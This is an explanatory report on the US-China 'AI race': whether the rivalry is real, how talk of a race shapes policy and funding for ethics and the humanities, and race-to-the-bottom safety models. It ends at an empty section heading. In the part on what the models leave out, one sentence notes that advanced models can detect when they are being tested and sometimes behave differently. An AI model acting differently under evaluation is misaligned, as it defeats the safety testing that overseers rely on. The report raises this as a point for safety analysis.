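# Competition between countries to lead in AI and its effect on ethics, the humanities and the social sciences

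## What is the AI race between countries, and what is it said to crowd out?

In July 2026 the White House announced that it wanted to move federal research money from universities to individual scientists and AI projects, a shift worth billions of dollars according to *Trump to steer billions from universities to AI and individual scientists* (Chow, 2026). The president's science adviser, Kratsios, argued in his report *Science* (2026) that the country needed the change partly because China now matches American research spending by some measures.

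The "AI race" is the common name for the competition among governments, above all those of the United States and China, to build and use more capable AI than their rivals. Supporters believe that the leading country will be richer and safer and will set the rules for everyone else. Some critics worry that governments in the race neglect the rules that keep AI safe and fair. Others fear that history, the arts and social science will lose money and students to technical fields.

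In this report, race framing means describing AI development as a contest between countries that one will win and the others lose. For example, *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House strategy of July 2025, describes itself as "America's roadmap to win the race". A country can also want to be good at AI without seeing it as a contest. A health ministry that pays for AI because its hospitals are short of radiologists can succeed without any other country failing.

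### How governments came to speak of a race

China's cabinet, the State Council, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The council wrote that AI had become "a new focus of international competition" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). It wanted China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. It admitted that China lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Rivalry was only one of the council's motives. It also hoped that AI would drive economic growth and help with the care of an ageing population. It wanted ethical norms for AI in some areas by 2020, and laws and ways to assess AI's security by 2025.

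Six weeks later, on 1 September 2017, Vladimir Putin spoke about AI at an event for the first day of the Russian school year, which more than a million pupils were expected to watch online. The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) records his opening remarks, in which he urged them to outdo "our competitors all over the world". Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, reported his best-known line, that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". Meyer also reported a less widely quoted part of the speech, in which Putin called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to gain a monopoly and promised that, if Russia led, it would share its know-how as it shares nuclear technology. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of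 Power* (2018) credits the remark about ruling the world with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics. That seems to overstate its effect, given what Beijing had published in July. Russia's own national strategy, which runs to 2030, came only with a presidential order in October 2019, available in English as CSET's *Decree of the President of the Russian Federation* (2019).

In the United States, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a bipartisan group of 15 technologists, security professionals, executives and academics, turned the idea into formal advice in 2021. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, its leaders, Schmidt and Work, wrote that "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China". They welcomed competition because it speeds up innovation, though they wanted to race alongside partners for goals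 such as a vaccine. They also called the contest "a values competition", arguing that China was using AI for surveillance and repression and that democracies had to show another way of using it. On this view, winning is a way to protect ethics, and anyone who says that racing and ethics are opposed has to answer this argument.

NSCAI's *Final Report* warned that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon". Four years later, the Trump administration made that comparison in its AI strategy, *Winning the Race*, published on 23 July 2025. The introduction, excerpted in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), opens with a "race to achieve global dominance" and continues "Just like we won the space race".

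In the space race, both sides could judge their progress by milestones such as reaching orbit and landing on the moon. Scott points out in *Beyond the Space Race* that AI development has no such endpoint; even "artificial general intelligence", often named as the goal, has no agreed definition. If Scott is right, a government that sets another aim aside "until we have won" has no date for returning to it.

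### What is supposed to lose out

People often mention AI safety and AI ethics together. AI safety is work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control, such as testing whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon. AI ethics is work on what AI should be used for and how it affects people, including fairness, privacy, rights and accountability. One ethical question is whether people can learn why and appeal when a government office uses software to refuse them a benefit.

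The two need separate accounts because a government can tighten one and drop the other, sometimes in the same document. In AGORA's text of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration told NIST, the federal standards agency, to remove all references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to handling the risks of AI. It also ordered a new research programme on three safety problems: interpretability (working out why a model gives the answer it gives), control, and robustness against deliberate attack. It justified the programme on competitive grounds, saying that armed forces cannot easily rely on unpredictable systems.

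There is no sensible single answer to whether the plan weakened "safety and ethics". Even "ethics" is a little too broad here, because the administration also wanted to combat faked media in the courts, and to buy language models only from developers who keep them "free from top-down ideological bias". The buying requirement is a fairness rule of a sort, though it differs from the fairness rules the administration was removing.

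The humanities are the study of history, philosophy, languages, literature, religion and the arts. An AI race could lead to job losses both in humanities work that bears on AI, such as asking who is to blame when an automated weapon kills the wrong person, and in work that doesn't, such as the history of medieval trade. The social sciences, such as economics, sociology and political science, study how people and institutions behave. Some American bodies count social scientists in STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), so a rise in STEM funding does not necessarily mean that sociology lost funding.

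### Crowding out and general cuts

Crowding out happens when one field loses money, places or attention because they went to another. For example, a university crowds out French if it closes a post in French to hire a machine-learning lecturer. A general cut is different because every field gets less.

Suppose a funder gives out $100 million a year, with $20 million going to AI, $10 million to history and $70 million to everything else.

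| | Total | AI | History | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| General cut | 80 | 16 | 8 | 56 |
| Crowding out | 100 | 25 | 5 | 70 |
| Both at once | 80 | 25 | 5 | 50 |

In the last row, history has lost $5 million. An even cut of a fifth would have taken only $2 million. The other $3 million may have been crowded out by AI, which now has $9 million more than an even cut would have left it. But the funder may have thought its history programme was poor and wanted to shrink it anyway. Someone who saw only the history column could not tell the second case from the third.

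American science funding in 2026 looks most like the bottom row. Total federal research funding is set to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*), while agencies have committed more than $5 billion to an effort to speed up science with AI (Dahlkamp, 2026, *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research*). A field that shrinks in such a year may have been hurt by the overall cut, the shift of money to AI, or both.

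Crowding out also affects attention, which is harder to measure than money because nobody records it in a budget. A minister who spends the week on chip exports, for example, has less time for a privacy bill.

### The complaint in four steps

The charge against the AI race sounds like one claim and is really a chain of four:

1. Leaders believe that their country is in a race.
2. Because they believe it, they prize speed and technical skill.
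3. Other aims then lose money, rules or attention.
4. The loss does harm.

Each step can fail while the others hold, and the evidence for one is seldom evidence for the next.

Leaders clearly talk of a race, but they may not believe in it, and it may not be real. Such talk is useful to a politician who wants a budget passed, and Putin spoke of ruling the world two years before his government had an AI strategy.

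A good deal of evidence supports the claim that racing leads governments to favour speed and technical skill. In the 2025 plan, the first heading under "Accelerate AI Innovation" is about removing red tape. In *Chapter 10* of its 2021 report, the American commission NSCAI called for a new education act to fund students of mathematics, computer science, information science, data science and statistics. China's State Council asked for more master's and doctoral places in AI, and its education ministry soon issued orders to universities, translated in CSET's *AI Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education* (2018). Rankings may reinforce these priorities. Many governments aim, as a matter of policy, to climb the international indexes of AI "readiness". Researchers at Chatham House, a London policy institute, object that these indexes measure the wrong things, and would also consider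 the rule of law, a free press and education outside STEM.

Yet a government can compete to lead in AI and still want other kinds of knowledge. China's 2017 plan proposed "AI + X" degrees that would combine AI with other subjects, and it named psychology, sociology and law alongside mathematics and physics. It named no humanities subject, though "other disciplines" could include one. The commission modelled its education act on a 1958 American law passed in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik. That law promoted foreign languages as well as science and mathematics, according to NSCAI (2021). The commission also gave a practical reason for care, which was that if AI systems fail in unpredictable ways, leaders will not adopt them and Congress will not fund them. Competition might therefore lead a country to test its systems more.

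The race is also said to make other aims lose out, and Chatham House predicts two ways this may happen. Governments may ignore an ethical rule when they think an advantage is urgent enough. Or they may keep the rule but come to value it only as a way of getting ahead, in which case it is safe only as long as it helps. The second would be much harder to detect. The claim that other aims lose is weaker if AI is funded with new money. The 2021 commission wanted to raise federal spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. If a legislature adds such a sum to existing budgets, AI can gain funding and doctoral places without taking them from fields such as philosophy.

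Finally, the argument depends on these losses being harmful. Some rules achieve little, and the Trump administration argues for repeal on the grounds that many existing rules slow down useful work without enough benefit. Some degree programmes close because hardly anyone wants to take them. Critics answer that the harm appears later. Automating important public functions raises philosophical and legal problems, and in Chatham House's view a country educated only in STEM will be worse at resolving them. This forecast is plausible, but a person could reject it and still accept the rest of the argument.

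All four steps raise the question of whether the race caused a decline or only coincided with it. Kratsios gave several reasons for changing how America pays for research, and some have nothing to do with China. He argued that scientists lose nearly half of their federally funded research time to paperwork, and that breakthroughs in medicine have slowed. If a field was already shrinking before 2017, the language of the race cannot have started the decline, though it may have hastened it. It helps to know whether the same field shrank in countries that do not talk of racing, and whether the money it lost went to AI or was simply cut. The reasons officials give are also evidence, but weaker than they look, since an official who wants to cut a programme for some other reason may find that citing China is the most likely way to get the cut approved.

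## Are countries really racing, and does calling it a race change opinion?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, argues in his 2025 essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the AI race between the United States and China began as a fiction and in important ways still is one. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," he writes, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). He thinks that almost everyone who promotes the strong version of the story is in the West, and that people in China mostly think about AI in other terms.

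The strong version is about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which means AI that matches or outperforms people at most mental tasks. In this version, both governments are trying to build AGI first because the winner could use it to speed up its own research and weapons development until nobody could catch up, which strategists call a "decisive strategic advantage". In a 2025 article in The Wire China with Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the two countries will compete over AI as they do over much else. But a country can compete hard to sell AI, or to use it in its factories, without trying to be first to AGI. Much of the dispute comes from people using the word "race" for both.

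### Who promotes the story

*When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces who promoted the story of an AI race. One of the co-authors, a journalist, set out much of the evidence the following month in the Transformer article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook about a scandal over users' data, he warned them that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

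Palantir and Scale AI, which both sell AI to the armed forces, also urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China, and both won large contracts in the same years. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In January 2025 Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, ran a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War".

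Opponents of regulation found the story useful too. In 2024 Californian lawmakers considered SB 1047, which would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that American AI companies may win support from foreign governments as well as their own, since many states are afraid of being left out.

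All this is good evidence that companies gain from the story, but much weaker evidence that the story is false, since a company can profit from a claim that is true. Belief and financial interest are also hard to separate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a 2024 essay that the survival of the free world was at stake in AI. Shortly afterwards he started an investment fund that buys into energy companies, chips and data centres, and that reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. He may have started it because he believed what he had written.

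In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain why the motives still matter. They compare the technology lobby to earlier groups that had inside information, had a stake in competitive policies, and exaggerated foreign threats. Senators have few ways to check what AI companies tell them about Chinese laboratories.

The idea of a race also came from outside Silicon Valley. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Under President Biden, think tanks that helped shape chip policy had funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about global catastrophes. (The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the magazine discloses.) After reviewing academic and policy writing on the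 "AI cold war", He and Heeks concluded that the idea came largely from state actors and policy pundits who saw AI as a matter of national security. And American alarm began in 2017 with the Chinese State Council's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that "US-associated actors" almost entirely constructed the story gives this too little weight.

The sceptical literature is also smaller than it looks. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote or co-wrote several of its main pieces, and others rely on his work. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who helped write the *Triple Risk* paper, had already argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that no race to AGI was under way, though they granted that some people believed one had started.

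### What China wants from AI

The evidence from China mostly supports the sceptics. According to Transformer, China's AI+ Initiative, its fullest national plan for AI, never mentions AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It focuses on spreading AI through industry, most urgently to boost the economy and cope with demographic change. Beijing does mention general AI in the five-year plan it released in March 2026, but promises only to "explore development paths" for it. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, a comparison that does not suggest a race with a single winner.

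Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke reported in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close. They also saw no sign of a crash programme like the Manhattan Project. They argue that the race to AGI is real but is between American companies, which point to China to justify it.

In *China is running multiple AI races*, a Brookings commentary of March 2026, Kyle Chan writes that American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in pursuit of AGI, while Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and physical integration. Efficiency means getting good results from fewer or weaker chips, adoption means getting businesses and the public to use AI, and physical integration means putting AI into things like robots and factory machines. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) adds exports. Beijing favours cheap "open-weight"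 models, which anyone can download and run, because the country whose AI the world uses may become the dominant one.

Some of this may be due to necessity. Chan attributes the pattern to industry constraints as well as to policy. Chinese labs have fewer advanced chips than American ones and less money to spend. A lab with these limits has to be efficient whether or not it wants to build AGI, so its current choices are a poor guide to what it would do with more chips.

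Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, say they want AGI. Transformer plays this down by noting that Zhipu has raised around $2 billion, including from its stock-market launch, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. But Zhipu is a young company, and Alibaba, one of China's largest, would have been a fairer comparison.

In May 2026 the magazine also argued that a state AGI project would need centralised computing power and that Beijing had made no concerted move towards it. In September Osaji described centralising control over where data centres go as the first step in China's strategy, one laid out in the new five-year plan. Choosing sites is a much smaller step than pooling chips in a single project, though it would make such a project easier to organise.

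A bigger problem for the sceptics is that Washington has changed its idea of winning. Several of President Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is near. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said victory would mean that "the world runs on the American technology stack", that is, American chips, models and software. If that is the goal, China is competing for it too when it exports cheap models to everyone. Evidence that Beijing cares more about adoption than about AGI therefore supports Sacks's account of the race, though it counts against Aschenbrenner's.

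Chinese state media reject the word "race". In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, published in the state magazine *Beijing Review* after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, Liang (2026) asked whether the leading powers could compete without letting rivalry "harden into domination or permanent confrontation". Liang may mean it, but China also has good reason to talk like this because it wants the United States to sell it more chips.

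### Signs that the rivalry is real

American leaders do seem to believe in the race. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. In January 2025 Axios reporters who had spoken to senior officials on background wrote that the administration had planned all its moves to stop China from "beating us to the AI punch". Amadori and colleagues quote a longer passage, in which the reporters add that the officials were blunter in private than in public. This suggests the concern was sincere, since politicians who use a threat only to get budgets passed tend to sound more alarmed in public. Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and can be heard in Brookings' June 2026 podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI race* claiming to lead China "by a lot".

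For China, Amadori and colleagues cite the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan of investment in AI and robotics. They also cite reports that the authorities warned Chinese AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear that they would give away secrets or end up as bargaining chips. The warning suggests that the Chinese government regards these people as strategic assets. The investment is more ambiguous, because a government that only wanted more productive factories might spend the same way.

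Some American behaviour doesn't fit a race. The Trump administration has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by letting Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race, and they see nothing like the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. A government that expected the next few years to settle who dominates the world would be unlikely to let its rival buy the means to catch up.

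American companies still make the most capable models, but the best Chinese ones are close, some months behind at the end of 2026. In January 2026 a commentator for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, described Chinese labs as "doggedly in pursuit", sometimes nearer and sometimes further back. If an American lab reached superintelligence, Chinese labs would probably follow soon after, much as the Soviet Union followed with the atomic bomb, so a lead of a few months would be decisive only if the leader could use it at once. Like Scott, the commentator sees no finishing line, and prefers to speak of "winning the AI future". The small gap is weak evidence of anyone's aims, however, because a lab can stay close behind by copying, with no plan to overtake.

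The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two real and "barely controlled" AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. He thinks only money and physics limit them. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that the competition and its risks are real, but questions both the belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins for good and the policy of going as fast as possible while denying China technology.

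Graylin's position fits the evidence best. The United States and China are competing in AI. There is good evidence that the American government has been racing to build AGI, at least during the Biden years, but little evidence that the Chinese government has.

### How a mistaken belief could start a real race

A false belief can become true because people act on it. In the late 1950s, many American politicians greatly overestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. The United States ordered hundreds of its own and was well ahead by the time satellite photographs exposed the mistake. The Soviet Union then built up its forces until it caught up.

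The invented scores below illustrate the logic for a country that would prefer nobody to race. They show how good each outcome is for that country, with 4 the best.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **It races** | 3 | 2 |

If the country is sure what its rival will do, it should do the same. Matching a rival that holds back gets it 4 instead of 3, and matching one that races gets it 2 instead of 0. Usually it isn't sure. If the chance that the rival races is *p*, holding back is worth 4(1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, so racing is better once *p* is more than one third. A peaceful country will therefore race if someone persuades it that its rival has a 40% chance of racing. The rival sees this, raises its own estimate and starts to race as well, which makes the warning look correct even though both countries end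 up with 2 when they could have had 4.

This result depends on the scores. If outrunning a rival that holds back were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and correcting the false belief would not change that. Rendall and colleagues think the table's scores are closer to the real situation, because a race could end in disaster for both countries. They don't believe China is bent on racing to superintelligence, but they warn that it may feel compelled to if the American story becomes widely accepted.

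There are early signs of such a loop. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls on technology push China to seek leverage of its own, possibly even around Taiwan. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* (June 2026) reports that British contributors to a set of Cambridge essays also warned that the race framing could become self-fulfilling and narrow politicians' choices.

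One remark at a conference and some forecasts are not enough to show that American talk has changed Chinese policy. Stronger evidence would be, for example, a Chinese programme whose planners gave that talk as their reason. The two governments are also still speaking to each other. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) noted in mid-November that Trump and Xi were about to meet in Shenzhen and were expected to continue a dialogue on AI.

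### What the framing does to public opinion

Critics often assume that talk of a race makes people care less about safety. The evidence for this is thin.

The best-known experiment dates back to June 2018, when the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults. They published the results in 2019. They told everyone that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some respondents read nothing more. Others also read a short article, which either urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China, warned that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war, or combined that warning with an appeal to common humanity.

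Everyone then rated their agreement with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both, and most of the articles had little effect on their ratings. But readers of the plain warning about war favoured cooperation clearly more than investment. Readers of the patriotic article showed no similar preference for investment.

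This result is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that nationalist appeals will turn the public against restraint. But everyone in Zhang and Dafoe's study, including the comparison group, read about a race, so it tested arguments within the race framing and not the framing itself. The respondents also answered more than four years before ChatGPT came out, when few of them would have had firm views on AI.

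In the spring of 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project asked more than 3,000 American adults directly about AI safety and speed. Eric Schmidt, who had led the commission that told Congress to win the AI competition, founded the project. About 80% of respondents wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while only 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible.

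*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a conjoint experiment in seven countries, including China. Researchers showed people policies with randomly mixed features and used their choices to estimate how much each feature mattered. On average, respondents preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority and international rules to national ones, whichever use of AI the rules covered. People who saw AI as very risky or knew more about it were more supportive of regulation. Political ideology made no difference.

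The preference for international rules is striking, because a public that sees AI as a race might be expected to distrust them. But neither this experiment nor Gallup's poll tested whether people would still choose safety if it meant losing to China. The alternative to safety was innovation in the experiment and speed in the poll. People may accept less innovation in the abstract but feel differently once they hear that a rival will get it. To find out, researchers would have to ask half of a sample whether they support a safety rule "even if it slows AI down" and the other half whether they support it "even if China takes the lead", then compare the answers.

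### What counting words can show

In 2020 Andrew Imbrie and colleagues at CSET, a Washington research centre, analysed more than 4,000 English-language articles published over seven years. The number of articles presenting AI as a competition had grown, but their share of all articles about AI had fallen because coverage of other aspects had grown faster. The study ended well before ChatGPT and the first chip controls, so the share may have risen since.

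For later years, the counts at hand cover only single documents. OpenAI's advice to the White House on its 2025 AI plan mentions China more than 30 times and brings it into every policy proposal, including a request for looser copyright rules on the material that companies use to train AI. This is evidence of how OpenAI lobbies, but not of whether talk of competition has driven out talk of ethics across the press, congressional hearings or national strategies. To find that out, someone would have to count both kinds of language in the same large set of texts, year by year.

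Hearings at least show how far the idea has spread among politicians. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes two senators at a hearing in May 2025. Ted Cruz, a Republican, said that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, agreed that "we want to win against China". Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, argues that zero-sum thinking about AI has taken hold among Washington's policymakers and most of its think tanks.

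They disagreed about what the race meant for policy. Republicans tended to warn against too much regulation, while Democrats argued that well-designed guardrails help innovation. Politicians also split over the arrival in January 2025 of a strong model from the Chinese start-up DeepSeek. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", and wanted both parties to do more in response. David Sacks took it as proof that Trump had been right to scrap Biden's executive order on AI. Biden's officials cited the race as a reason to keep chips from China, and Sacks later cited it as a reason to keep Chinese AI running on American chips.

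A belief that can support opposite policies can't by itself explain why a government chose one of them. It may still limit the arguments that politicians are willing to make. At the May hearing, Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". A senator who thought some kinds of AI should be slowed down would have had to begin by explaining why that wouldn't help China.

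## Does rivalry push countries to cut safety, and does cutting it help them lead?

Fear of a rival can also lead a government to cut safety work on a technology it believes is dangerous. When each side lowers its standards because the other may, the result is a race to the bottom, which can happen even if no one is reckless or wants a disaster.

The best-known attempt to work out when rivalry would lead AI developers to cut safety is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short mathematical model from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to build the first very powerful AI.

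### A race to the bottom in numbers

Each team's capability is a single number that represents its talent, resources and know-how. The number is random, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow the team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*. The team with the highest score builds the AI first. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

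A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster, whoever causes it, at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, but thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A lab knows its budget, but it may have no idea how hard powerful AI is to build or which approach will work.

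All *n* teams then face the same choice. Armstrong and colleagues predicted what they would do by looking for a Nash equilibrium, here a safety level that no team would want to change if all the others had chosen it too. Suppose every team has chosen *s*, and one considers lowering its own level by a tiny amount, ε.

- The benefit is a better chance of winning, which rises by ε/μ. Any winner succeeds with probability *s*, so winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*. The cut therefore brings in ε*se*/μ.
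- The cost is a greater risk of disaster. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has now added ε to the chance of disaster. The cut therefore costs ε/*n*.

The team has no reason to change its level when the benefit equals the cost. That means *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives the formula in the paper:

*s* = μ/(*ne*), or 1 if this comes to more than 1

If two teams have μ = 1 and *e* = 1, the formula gives *s* = 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. When both teams start with full precautions (*s* = 1), each has a 50% chance of a safe win. If one drops to 0.9, its chance of finishing first rises to about 60% and its chance of a safe win to about 54%, so it has a reason to drop. The other team does the same, and they keep undercutting each other until both reach 0.5. They stop there because dropping to 0.4 would lower a team's chance of a safe win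 from 25% to about 24%, but that 25% is already half the chance each had at the start.

Adding a third team lowers *s* to 1/3 and raises the risk of disaster to 67%. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by being careless, while a small cut in safety improves its chances by as much as before. Less enmity reduces the risk, and two teams with *e* = 0.5 choose *s* = 1, which eliminates it. Raising μ to 2 also eliminates the risk, even between bitter enemies, because differences in capability then matter so much that cutting safety seldom changes who wins.

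These percentages come from invented inputs and are not forecasts. The useful results are that more competitors, more hostility and a technology that rewards skimping on safety all raise the danger. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between rivals, sharing discoveries and merging teams. Some of that could happen within a country. If two hostile countries each merged their three labs into one, the number of teams would fall from six to two and, with μ and *e* both at 1, the risk would fall from 83% to 50%.

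### Why it can be dangerous to know a rival's strength

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. The table uses their formulas to give the risk of disaster with two teams.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

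In every row, the outcome is safest when teams know nothing about their own strength, because they can't tell whether cutting safety would help them. A team that knows it is weak can see that cutting safety is its only hope of winning.

When both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level is the gap between them divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose that *e* is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its rival can overtake by choosing just under 0.5, which gives it a nearly 50% chance of a safe win instead of a certain loss. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.1, where the rival would have to give up all precautions to overtake and would gain nothing by it. The leader then wins, with a 90% chance of disaster. If it had been ahead by 0.5, it could have kept its safety level at 0.5.

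This explains why the last row of the table gets worse when the teams learn about each other. If each team knows only its own capability, the danger comes from weak winners, and a weak team can win only if the other is weak too. If each also knows the other's, two strong teams with similar capabilities will cut their precautions as well. In the middle row, however, open knowledge is safer than private knowledge. The abstract's claim that danger increases the more teams know is therefore too strong, as the paper's own discussion of lower enmity shows.

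### Luck and laggards

In the Oxford model the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added it to a race between two states. If the states' scores are *k* and *k*′, the chance that the first one wins is

exp(*mk*) / [exp(*mk*) + exp(*mk*′)]

The number *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. If one state's score is 0.1 higher than the other's, it wins 52% of the time when *m* is 1, about 65% when *m* is 6 and 99% when *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the race approaches the one Armstrong and colleagues described.

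Luck generally makes the race safer, because a state has little reason to run extra risks for an advantage that chance may wipe out. Once luck is included, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that knowing a rival's capability is more dangerous than not knowing it only when small leads are very decisive. In their main example, this happens when *m*, which measures how decisive small leads are, is above about 6. Below that, open knowledge is safer because states often discover they are far apart and compete less hard.

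They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries went on publishing their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to predict when it would have a bomb. It spent heavily on the project, and in 1945 it tested a device that one of its physicists, Edward Teller, had feared might ignite the atmosphere. Rivalry was certainly a motive. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known Germany would fail to build one. But the example is weaker evidence about safety than it looks, because the team had calculated before the test that igniting the atmosphere was very unlikely, and because America's entry into the war explains the secrecy and spending at least as well as a change in the odds does.

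Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser's tests are dangerous too, both states take fewer precautions, because each bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with its rival. This version is closer to competition in AI, where the country in second place also releases its models.

A race can be more dangerous when one state is somewhat behind than when the competitors are level, according to *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe. In their model, states can wait until they understand a technology better before using it. A state has little to gain by cutting corners if it is far behind or isn't very hostile to the leader. The danger comes from a hostile state that is behind but could still win. It would probably lose if it played safe, so it cuts corners, and the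 risk to everyone falls if it catches up. A policy of keeping China a short way behind the United States might therefore keep China in the position where it has the most to gain by cutting corners.

### What the models leave out

All of these models assume that safety work slows a developer down. Some precautions do, such as holding back a finished AI system for six months while outsiders test it. Other safety work makes the product better, since few customers want a coding assistant that ignores its instructions. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one reader of the Oxford model objected that teams need some safety for their AI to be effective at all.

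That reply works well for everyday faults but poorly for rare disasters, because customers will not notice if a developer skips a test for a catastrophe that probably won't happen. Such tests are also difficult to do well. Rendall and colleagues point to evidence that the most advanced models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result. A developer who wants real assurance therefore has to spend more time on testing.

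Rivalry may put more pressure on AI ethics than on safety. In these models, teams hold back only because a disaster would hurt the winner as much as anyone else. But when a government uses unfair software to decide who gets a benefit, most of the harm falls on the people it turns down, so a government in a hurry has less reason of its own to hold back.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team knows how dangerous its choices are. But developers disagree about this, and Rendall and colleagues warn that the least cautious of them may determine what happens to everyone. Some rivals may also hate each other more than the Oxford model allows, since it stops at *e* = 1, where a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Rendall and colleagues quote three strategists who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might think this way about AI. Anyone who did would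 accept even more risk than the formula predicts.

Governments can pass laws that bind all their own companies, and rival countries can make agreements. The basic model includes neither, so it shows how competitors would act without such laws or agreements.

### The case for leading first

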